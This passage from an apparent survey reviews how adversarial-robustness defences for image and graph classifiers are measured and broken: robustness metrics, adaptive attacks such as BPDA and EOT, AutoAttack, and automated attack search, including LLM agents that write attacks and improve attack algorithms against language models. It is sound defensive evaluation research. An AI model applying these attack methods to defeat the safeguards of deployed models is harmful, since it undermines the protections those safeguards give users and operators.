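| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The best defence under ℓ∞ ranked in the bottom half under every other distance. A defence trained against three distances at once still ranked low under one of them. The rankings agreed much better on ImageNet, where three networks from one research group, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, were in the top four of ten under all four distances.

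### The Defense Optimality Index

The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues, which compares each defence with an imaginary model as good as the pool's best on every image, is a ratio of average distances:

index = (average distance for the defence) / (average, over images, of the largest distance any defence achieves)

In the example of A and B, the larger distance is 2 on the inputs where B is weak and 4.5 on the others, so the imaginary model's average is 3.25. A scores 2/3.25, or 62%, and B scores 77%. A third defence, C, misclassifies half of the inputs without any attack but withstands changes of up to 6 on the other half, where B is weak. Including C raises the imaginary model's average to 5.25. A's score falls to 38% and B's to 48%, although neither defence has changed, and C comes first with 57%.

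A's and B's scores fall by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Adding a defence to the pool never reorders those already in it, because all defences share the same denominator and the integral runs past the point where every curve has reached zero. But the scores themselves depend on the pool, so a score means little on its own. The best CIFAR-10 defence scored 87.7% under ℓ∞ and the best under ℓ0 scored 72.2%, but the lower ℓ0 score could simply mean that different defences do best on different images under ℓ0. Scionis and colleagues list the dependence on the pool as a limitation, and have published a fixed pool so that later defences face the same comparison. A new defence that did much better than that pool could then score above 100%.

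C's first place illustrates a different problem. The index gives equal weight to all budgets up to the largest distance in the pool, instead of using a single budget, so very large distances on some images can make up for errors on unaltered ones. The CIFAR-10 results contain a milder case. The defence with the highest index, 87.7%, kept 66.7% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while the runner-up, with an index of 83.8%, kept 67.9%. The winner's lead must therefore come from other budgets, and which defence is better still depends on the budgets that matter to the user.

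### The floor in the graph measure

For global attacks on graphs, the RAUC counts only the part of the curve above the MLP's accuracy. A defence that quickly falls below that accuracy scores close to zero, however far it falls afterwards. SVD-GCN, which simplifies the adjacency matrix before using it, fell below 24% accuracy on Cora-ML when Mujkanovic and colleagues changed 2% of the edges, and its RAUC was below 0.02. A defence that fell below the MLP's accuracy just as quickly but levelled off at 60% would score about the same.

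Measurements in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) show how much such a floor can hide. The experiments used local attacks on Cora-ML against many defences, including two that limit the influence of unusual neighbours. SoftMedian replaces the average over a paper's neighbours with something close to a median, and TWIRLS-T can ignore links between papers that look too different. The table gives the percentage of target papers classified correctly.

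| Budget (% of the target's links) | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftMedian | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS-T | 82.0 | 70.7 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

If we join the points with straight lines and count only the area above the MLP, TWIRLS-T leads SoftMedian by about 4%. But over the whole range, its average accuracy is 55% and SoftMedian's is 40%. Accuracies at the smaller budgets vary by several points or more between runs, but the gap at 150% and 200% is far larger. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoid this particular problem for local attacks by using the ordinary area.

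Stopping the area at the MLP's accuracy assumes that the user knows how heavily someone has altered the graph and will switch to the MLP in time. A user who doesn't know will keep relying on the defence, so it matters a great deal to them whether it classifies 41% or 9% of the papers correctly.

The floor also makes the score depend on how good the MLP is. Under global attacks, Hou and colleagues measured these accuracies for two undefended networks, a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour:

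| Budget (% of all edges) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 |
| GAT | 83.5 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 65.0 |

The MLP's accuracy was 65.0%. Above that level, the area under GAT's curve is 17% larger than the area under GCN's. If the MLP's accuracy had been 75% and the curves were the same, GCN's area would be 9% larger, because the integral would end soon after GAT overtook GCN.

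Attacks that change the papers' words need a different baseline, because these attacks can make an MLP misclassify papers. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation, which ignores the words and spreads the known topics along the links. Its accuracy would differ from the MLP's, so scores for the two kinds of attack would not be comparable.

### Clean accuracy and the area

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the defences with the highest clean accuracy also tended to have the highest RAUC. They concluded that there was no trade-off between accuracy and robustness for the defences they tested against changes to links. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because the curve starts at the clean accuracy. Suppose that accuracy starts at a and falls in a straight line, losing s points per unit of budget, until it reaches the MLP's accuracy m. The area above the floor is then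 a triangle:

area = (a − m)² / (2s)

With m at 65%, raising clean accuracy from 83% to 86% increases the area by 36%, even if the defence loses accuracy at the same rate. The same three points increase the ordinary area by only about 4% if the average accuracy over the whole range is 70%.

Higher clean accuracy doesn't always mean a larger area, though, because defences also differ in how fast they lose accuracy. In the global attacks by Hou and colleagues, APPNP, an undefended design, had the highest clean accuracy of the graph networks, at 86.3%. TWIRLS-T had the lowest, at 82.8%, but its area above the MLP was 44% larger than APPNP's. Göpfert and colleagues plot a more extreme case from earlier work. One linear classifier averages many weak clues, so it is very accurate, but a small change to every clue can mislead it. Another uses a single strong clue that is wrong more often but much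 harder to reverse. The first classifier has the larger area when the perturbation limit is low enough, and the second does when the limit is high enough.

Clean accuracy and area rise together in the results of Mujkanovic and colleagues, therefore, partly because of arithmetic and partly because of the defences they tested. Tuning may also have contributed. They adjusted the settings of most defences to improve robustness without losing clean accuracy, and the tuned versions were nearly always better on both measures. If some defences responded to tuning better than others, clean accuracy and area would rise together even without a deeper connection. They also allow that stronger defences might show a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

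### Using the area with the curve

Mujkanovic and colleagues publish both the curves and the areas under them, because many defences and attacks are hard to compare on a crowded plot. Scionis and colleagues call the area a complement to the curve, and advise choosing between two defences according to which part of the curve matters most for the intended use. Risse and colleagues want the curve to become the standard tool.

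The area also has an advantage over accuracy at a single budget. Training can push a network's decision boundaries just beyond the budget that researchers will test, which improves the reported accuracy but little else. The curves of networks trained at a budget of 0.1 on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing changed slope near 0.1, which Risse and colleagues saw as a possible sign of this. Such a network benefits less when it is judged by an area that extends well past 0.1, although only the curve would show the change of slope.

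If one curve is at least as high as another at every budget up to the limit, lowering the limit or changing the weighting of the budgets cannot reverse the comparison of their areas. Under ℓ∞, for example, the CIFAR-10 defence with the highest index (87.7%) has a higher curve at every budget than the network trained against three distances (45.6%). When two curves cross, the budget at which they cross is often more useful than the difference between their areas. The curves for A and B cross at a budget of 2, so A is the better choice against attackers with smaller budgets and B against those with larger ones.

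## How attacks are adapted to a defence, and how the adaptation fails

Attacks are searches, and a defence can disrupt the search without making the model any more robust. PGD, for example, repeats this step:

x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇ₓL))

L is the attacker's loss, a number that should rise as the model comes closer to a wrong answer. α is the step size, and Proj moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The search fails if the gradient is zero or random, if L can rise without bringing a wrong answer closer, or if the steps are too few or the wrong size. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless but leaves the adversarial examples in place. To adapt an attack, people work out which part of the search failed and replace it.

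The most detailed account of this work is the 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences. They picked defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, so each had already passed peer review. They looked for variety in the underlying ideas and reported on every defence they picked. For each, they read the paper and the code, wrote down guesses about what the original evaluation had missed, and tested those guesses until an attack worked. The teams behind twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results.

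Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined, three had none and most of the others had tried at least one. These attacks were too weak, often because researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues built stronger attacks using existing techniques.

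### Gradients that are missing or random

Some defences process an image before the classifier sees it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG file. Compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the image through the real defence to get the model's output, but compute the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the processing. If the processing barely changes the image, that function can be g(x) = x, which passes the gradient back through the processing step unchanged.

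*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests this on AI agents that look at web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to attack through it. The test covered only 60 pages, so the 8.3% could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that BPDA is a kind of transferred attack whose surrogate is almost identical to the defence. How well it works depends on how closely the surrogate matches the defence. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of 0s and 1s. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), an attack that used g(x) = x as the surrogate left this defence with 18.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to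 3.7% when a small network trained to imitate the encoding replaced g.

Random defences need a different remedy. If the model adds fresh noise each time it sees an image, each gradient partly reflects the noise, and the next step may undo the last. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over n random draws r₁, …, rₙ at every step:

∇ₓL ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f with randomness rᵢ)

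ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its inventors attacked it using BPDA with several restarts, but they based each step on a single random draw. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack, the model kept 35% accuracy. Averaging over 40 draws per step reduced that to 15%. For a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same type of network achieves with adversarial training alone. This is probably because the attack used in training was also too weak, so the network had learned to resist only weak attacks.

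An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker averages. Mixup inference blends the input with other random images and averages the model's answers. Its inventors ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients within each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above what the same network achieved without the defence (42.5%).

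### A loss that rises only when the attack improves

An attack with perfect gradients still fails if it maximises the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences, asymmetrical adversarial training, has a separate detector for each category. In one version, the model answers with the category whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low. The inventors attacked this version by trying to raise the highest score among the wrong categories.

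Suppose the cat detector gives a picture of a cat a score of 3, and the dog detector gives it 1. A change that adds 2 to both scores raises the attacker's loss from 1 to 3, but the model still answers "cat", now by 5 to 3. The change uses some of the attack's budget without bringing the model any closer to a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong category in turn, raising its score relative to the highest score among the other categories. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. They had expected this defence to survive because its inventors seemed to have done everything right.

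A second case shows that averaging over randomness doesn't help if the loss is wrong. A defence called "The Odds are Odd" adds noise to the input and rejects it if the model's scores shift in an unusual way. This test easily detects ordinary attacks. PGD keeps optimising after the label has changed, so the model becomes unusually confident in the wrong answer. Minimum-norm attacks stop right at the decision boundary, where a little noise flips the answer back. The defence's inventors tried PGD with EOT, which rarely succeeded, and claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at a budget of 8/255.

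Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack to alter the input until the network's scores matched its scores for a genuine image from another category. Combined with expectation over transformation (EOT), this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

### Signs of a failed attack

Some results are hard to explain unless the attack has failed. One is a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one. Someone with full access to a model can do everything that someone with limited access can, so the white-box attack must be making poor use of the extra access.

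K-winners-take-all is a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image switch units on and off, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is valid only in a tiny region. The inventors reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, but it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then attacked using the overall slope of the loss, estimated from 20,000 random points around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

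The defence's inventors also tested attacks transferred from an independently trained copy of the network, and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. They say the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

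If a black-box attack lowers a defence's accuracy more than a white-box attack does, the accuracy measured under the white-box attack overstates the defence's robustness, and the black-box figure may overstate it too. Even when the white-box attack does better, its figure may be too high, because a randomised defence can hinder both kinds of attack. ME-Net's inventors, for example, had tried two black-box attacks, and both did badly.

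Accuracy that stays high at very large budgets is another warning sign. One defence trains an ensemble of networks, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question about the category, and reads the pattern of answers as an error-correcting code. Its inventors reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. But with a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten equally common categories. The inventors instead took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that there was no gradient masking.

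The attack failed because a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the chain and switched to a different loss, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starting points for each, brought it below 5%. The high accuracy at a budget of 0.5 had shown that the original attack was failing there, but not how much it had overestimated the defence's accuracy under attack at 0.031. A curve that reaches zero doesn't prove that an attack is good either, because even a poor attack can succeed when the budget is large enough.

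Accuracy may also still be falling when an attack stops. Another ensemble, trained so that its members disagree about the wrong categories, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, under attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
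| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no difference. An evaluator who stopped there would have seen accuracy level off at 10%, but a different attack reduced it to zero. That attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

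Attacks are suspect when they should give similar results but don't. In the evaluation of one detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and more than 32% of the time with another, although switching between these losses usually changes the success rate by a few percentage points at most. The PGD code lacked the sign function in the formula above, so its steps were tiny whenever the model was confident. An adaptive attack is also suspect if it does hardly better than one that ignores the defence, as happened with one version of mixup inference. In both cases the attack needs checking, but the defence could still turn out to be robust.

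### AutoAttack and RobustBench

To compare defences without depending on each attacker's skill, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack. Its four attacks run in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

- PGD with automatically adjusted steps and the usual training loss
- the same method with a loss based on the gaps between the model's scores, which doesn't change if the scores are all multiplied by a constant
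- a minimum-norm attack that aims at particular wrong categories
- Square Attack, a black-box attack.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so nobody can make a defence look better by choosing weak ones. The perturbation budgets are also fixed, at 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on published models, almost all of them had lower robust accuracy than originally reported.

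To keep results comparable, RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences mostly just make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard attack works well on all of them. A high place on the leaderboard therefore means that a defence did well among those that a fixed attack can test fairly.

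AutoAttack seems to be close to the best attack currently available against adversarial training. Yao and colleagues searched for better attacks on five top RobustBench models, all based on adversarial training, and lowered their accuracy by at most another 0.08 points. AutoAttack can be less effective against other defences. It was run on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, and only partly succeeded on two that they had broken completely.

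In a similar case, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a model from the inventors of k-winners-take-all from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%. After this case, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack print a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

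### Dummy classes

A recent family of defences meets all three of RobustBench's restrictions, yet AutoAttack still badly overestimates its robustness. For K real categories, the network outputs 2K scores, one for each real category and one for a matching dummy category. Training teaches the network to classify clean images of cats as "cat" and adversarially altered ones as "dummy cat". The defence then converts any dummy answer to the matching real category, so both answers count as "cat".

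Suppose the scores are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". An ordinary attack tries to push the score for "cat" below the highest of the others. If it lowers "cat" to 2.5, it has reached its goal, but "dummy cat" now has the highest score and the defence still answers "cat". To succeed, the attacker has to get some other score above both 2.5 and 3. As Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, put it, the right condition is

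max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < max over all other i of zᵢ

where z_y is the score for the true category and z_{y+K} the score for its dummy.

The attack lowers the scores of the real category and its dummy class at the same time, with most of the weight on whichever is higher. The weight on the real category is α = 1/(1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_{y+K}))), where c controls how sharply the attack switches between the two. A smooth switch worked better than an abrupt one. The table gives the results at a budget of 8/255 for dummy classes combined with standard adversarial training (PGD-AT) or one of two variants.

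| Training, with dummy classes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |

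On CIFAR-10, the adapted attack reverses the order of the three defences. The defence that AutoAttack ranks first comes last, because its measured robustness falls by 29 points while MART's falls by only 10. On CIFAR-100, the order stays the same. AutoAttack's weaker results weren't due to too few steps, since it used about 4,900, and the adapted attack overtook it on the first defence after three steps.

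These networks are ResNet-18s, for which Tramèr and colleagues give a robust accuracy of more than 40% with ordinary adversarial training. The comparison is rough because training details differ, but it suggests that dummy classes made the networks less robust in exchange for higher clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, dummy classes had appeared to improve both robustness and clean accuracy.

### Diffusion-based purification

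Another popular defence adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise before classification. This is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the noise. The defence is difficult to test because it combines two of the obstacles above, randomness and a gradient that has to pass through a long chain of steps, up to several hundred according to *NADD* (2026).

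BPDA avoids the chain by assuming that purification leaves the image unchanged, but this assumption fits diffusion models poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers affect clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave them nearly unchanged, while diffusion models noticeably alter their structure, so BPDA works much less well against diffusion purifiers. A diffusion purifier may therefore survive BPDA only because the attack approximates it badly.

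*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that re-evaluations with better attacks found these defences less robust than first estimated. One re-evaluation found a robust accuracy of 45.83%. Researchers now commonly use PGD with EOT, which averages gradients over random draws, and *NADD* uses 20 draws. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 gradients per image, each computed through the purifier.

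The compute these attacks require leads to compromises. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) tests on 512 images, as earlier work did, and uses 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet. With 512 images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is enough to hide small differences between defences. The 20-step attacks on ImageNet are a greater concern because they may stop long before accuracy levels off.

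Researchers also still disagree about how to count success against a randomised defence. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified some unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time by chance. An attacker who can submit such an image 20 times, unaltered, has at least a 64% chance of seeing an error. Robust accuracy therefore depends on whether the attacker gets one try or many, and evaluations that differ on this aren't comparable.

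### Automating the search for attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool can evaluate defences comprehensively. They argue informally that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, for example by adding dummy classes. The argument applies to any fixed procedure, including one that searches for attacks, but it leaves open how many real defences a good search would break.

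Yao and colleagues noticed that hand-made adaptive attacks reuse the same parts, so they built a tool that tries combinations of them. It first looks for steps in the network that it can delete or replace using BPDA. Then it tries 64 combinations of attack method, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, tests those on more images, and keeps narrowing them this way until one is left. It repeats this search on the images that are still classified correctly, to build a sequence of three attacks.

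On 10 of 24 defences, the tool's attacks fooled the model on more images than AutoAttack did, by 3 to 51 percentage points. On the other 14, the results were about the same. The largest gain was on a defence that rejects suspicious inputs. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 77.64%, and the best attack by the defence's inventors reduced it to 31.6%. The tool reduced it to 39.54% with three attacks and to 26.87% with eight, so it needed more than three attacks to do better than the inventors.

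The tool didn't always match human experts. For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues removed the method that Tramèr and colleagues had used, to see if the tool could find another. It reduced accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the hand-made attack. On another k-winners network, raising the time limit for each attack from three to 30 seconds per image lowered the remaining accuracy from 63.56% to 17.70%. Yao and colleagues accept that a search can only use the parts it has, and that people still have to invent new kinds of attack.

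Agents based on language models can in principle go further, because they can read a defence's code and write new attack code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on clean inputs. The task has four stages, and the table shows on how many of the 51 published implementations an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each stage.

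| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and read its scores | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Make a one-step gradient attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Many defences dropped out at the first stage because their code was old or awkward, which has little to do with robustness. In the later failures, the agent failed to adapt the attack properly. In one case it replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one that added up the pixels. When gradients existed but pointed in unhelpful directions, the agent never found a remedy.

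The published July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* has higher figures. A group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences. These models are well over a year old, so current agents would probably do better.

By March 2026, agents were improving the attack algorithms themselves, at least for language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received more than 30 existing algorithms and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. Against one model trained to resist attack, the best new algorithm succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier one. The agents mostly combined ideas from existing algorithms and tuned settings, and they did much worse without access to the earlier algorithms. *Claudini* proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any new defence.

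That would be a higher standard than a fixed package of attacks, but it isn't quite adaptation. The algorithm with the perfect score had been developed on other, unrelated models, so it succeeded because it was a better general search method, without exploiting anything particular to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts still routinely broke language-model defences that had withstood automated attacks. An attacker could break dummy classes without a better search method, just by noticing how the defence turns scores into an answer, which a person or an agent can read in its code.

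## Graph neural networks: every defence tested with every other's attack

By 2020 nearly every paper proposing an image defence included an adaptive attack, but papers on graph defences almost never did. Their usual test was an attack transferred from an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues built adaptive attacks against seven of these defences, then tested each defence with the attacks built for the others. The resulting transfer table has a row for each model tested and a column for each model they built an attack against.

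### The seven defences

They surveyed 49 defences from major conferences and journals and sorted them by whether they clean up the graph, change the training or change the network's architecture. They picked one defence, usually the most cited, from nearly every subgroup. They fixed the choice before running any experiments and reported the results for all seven, so they can't have kept only the defences that turned out to be weak. They left out adversarial training and related methods, which account for ten of the 49, so their results don't cover those.

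| Defence | Method |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between papers that have too few words in common |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns |
| ProGNN | Learns a corrected graph along with the network's weights, favouring few links, simple structure and similar neighbours |
| GRAND | Blanks out parts of the papers' descriptions at random, mixes descriptions across neighbourhoods, and trains a plain network to give consistent answers |
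| GNNGuard | Filters out neighbours with dissimilar descriptions, in every layer |
| RGCN | Treats each description as a range of possible values and gives uncertain values less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over a paper's neighbours with something close to a median |

The eighth model, an undefended GCN, is the baseline. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned it in the same way as the defences. Many of the defences had done badly with their published settings, but any that still fail after tuning do so with settings chosen in their favour.

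The experiments used two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, each split at random five times into papers for training, validation and testing. Global attacks could change up to 15% of all links. Local attacks targeted 120 papers per split, with 1 to 25 links each.

### Building the attacks

Gradient attacks can't be applied directly to a graph's links, because each link is either present or absent. PGD therefore lets each entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. It then treats the change to each entry as the probability of flipping that link, samples several graphs from these probabilities, and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

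For poisoning, an attacker can reuse a graph found this way and let the model train on it. A stronger method, Metattack, computes the gradient through the whole training procedure, so it estimates how the trained model's error would change if a given link had been different from the start. Metattack changes one link at a time. Mujkanovic and colleagues combined its gradients with PGD to make Meta-PGD, which was often stronger.

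The attacks also needed a carefully chosen loss. A paper's margin, m, is the score of its true topic minus the highest score of any other topic, so the model is wrong when m is negative. An attack that simply lowers the average margin can waste its budget on papers that the model already gets wrong. Pushing one paper from −1 to −4 lowers the average as much as pushing another from 2 to −1, but only the second push changes the model's answer. Lowering the average of tanh(m) instead fixes this, because tanh flattens out at both ends. The first push then lowers the sum by 0.24 and the second by 1.73.

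The most effective local attack was also the simplest. It tries every possible change to a single link, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats. Because it uses no gradients, gradient masking does not protect against it.

Some defences took much more effort to attack than others. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour, because the attackers only had to avoid adding links between papers with too few words in common. SVD-GCN took three days. ProGNN needed a collection of tricks. The graphs PGD found worked only if the attacked model had started training from the same random numbers as the attackers' copy, so the attackers trained several copies from different starting points and picked one at random for each step of the attack. Because ProGNN is slow to train, they left one term out of the copies' training loss, then tested the finished attack on the complete defence.

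### Adaptive and non-adaptive results

Adaptive attacks reduced the area under the robustness curve by an average of 40% compared with non-adaptive attacks, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases. When the area falls by 40%, the non-adaptive estimate is two thirds higher than the adaptive one. The global non-adaptive attacks were also stronger than usual. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran every attack method on an ordinary GCN and, at each budget, transferred the altered graph that harmed it most, while most earlier work had relied on a single method.

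The changes in accuracy are less dramatic. On Cora-ML, every model except SVD-GCN still classified more than 70% of the test papers correctly after a poisoning attack on 2.5% of the links or an evasion attack on 5%. The areas shrink so much because, for global attacks, they count only accuracy above the MLP's.

Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the rest did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their inventors had reported. The advantage also depended on the data, with GRAND doing well on Citeseer and less well on Cora-ML. Researchers developed most graph defences on these two networks, so the defences may do even worse on others. This is hard to check because few of them can handle much larger graphs.

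### The transfer table

The table shows results for global attacks on Cora-ML. For each model, Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest altered graph at every budget and ran all the other models on the same graphs. Together, these graphs make up that model's envelope. The numbers are relative areas (RAUCs) in percent, and results for a model under its own attack are in bold.

Areas under poisoning attacks:

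| Model tested | GCN's attack | Jaccard-GCN's | RGCN's | ProGNN's | GNNGuard's | GRAND's | Soft-Median-GDC's | SVD-GCN's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | **12** | 14 | 11 | 10 | 22 | 12 | 11 | 51 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20 | **10** | 18 | 14 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 49 |
| RGCN | 15 | 17 | **11** | 12 | 23 | 13 | 13 | 53 |
| ProGNN | 14 | 17 | 12 | **10** | 25 | 12 | 11 | 53 |
| GNNGuard | 26 | 22 | 20 | 15 | **10** | 18 | 18 | 48 |
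| GRAND | 16 | 18 | 13 | 13 | 28 | **13** | 14 | 53 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 18 | 23 | 15 | 12 | 32 | 14 | **12** | 55 |
| SVD-GCN | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 29 | 16 | 15 | **2** |

Areas under evasion attacks:

| Model tested | GCN's attack | Jaccard-GCN's | RGCN's | ProGNN's | GNNGuard's | GRAND's | Soft-Median-GDC's | SVD-GCN's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | **21** | 26 | 26 | 28 | 38 | 37 | 29 | 51 |
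| Jaccard-GCN | 31 | **18** | 34 | 36 | 34 | 43 | 35 | 50 |
| RGCN | 28 | 30 | **22** | 32 | 41 | 34 | 33 | 53 |
| ProGNN | 27 | 29 | 29 | **21** | 38 | 37 | 32 | 52 |
| GNNGuard | 39 | 36 | 40 | 38 | **15** | 44 | 39 | 49 |
| GRAND | 36 | 39 | 33 | 40 | 45 | **23** | 37 | 53 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 40 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 47 | 44 | **29** | 55 |
| SVD-GCN | 28 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 | 25 | 28 | **2** |

In the first table, GNNGuard's area is 26 when it trains on the graphs built to attack the GCN and 10 when it trains on the graphs built to attack GNNGuard itself. Every number in a row is an upper bound on that defence's true area, so the lowest is the tightest bound and the others add no information.

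A column compares different defences on the same altered graphs, but the comparison is unfair because the attack was designed for only one of the models. GNNGuard comes last under both poisoning and evasion when the attack was designed for it, but first under poisoning and second under evasion when the attack was designed for the GCN.

The model's own attack is the strongest in 15 of the 16 rows. The exception is the GCN under poisoning, where its own attack leaves 12 and three others leave 10 or 11. For GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC under poisoning, the best attack from another model ties with their own after rounding.

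The exception affects the comparison with the baseline. If one uses only the bold numbers for poisoning, five of the seven defences have a smaller area than the GCN, partly because the GCN's own attack was comparatively weak. With the lowest number in each row, the GCN's area is 10 and only SVD-GCN's is smaller. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoid this mistake in their main results by including the transferred attacks in every model's envelope. Most of these gaps are only one or two points, and the table doesn't show how much the areas varied between the five splits.

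### Why ProGNN's attacks carry over

The poisoning attack built for ProGNN works well on every model tested. It leaves an average area of 13 on the seven other models, compared with 18 for the attack built for the GCN and 25 for the one built for GNNGuard. It also damages the GCN more than the attack built for the GCN does.

For evasion, however, the attack designed for ProGNN leaves an average of 35 on the other models, slightly more than the 33 left by the attacks for the GCN, Jaccard-GCN, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC. So targeting ProGNN does not always produce attacks that transfer well.

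One likely reason the poisoning attack on ProGNN also hurts the GCN is that it began as an attack on the GCN. Meta-PGD quickly got stuck on ProGNN, so Mujkanovic and colleagues started the search from a graph that Meta-PGD had already altered to attack the GCN.

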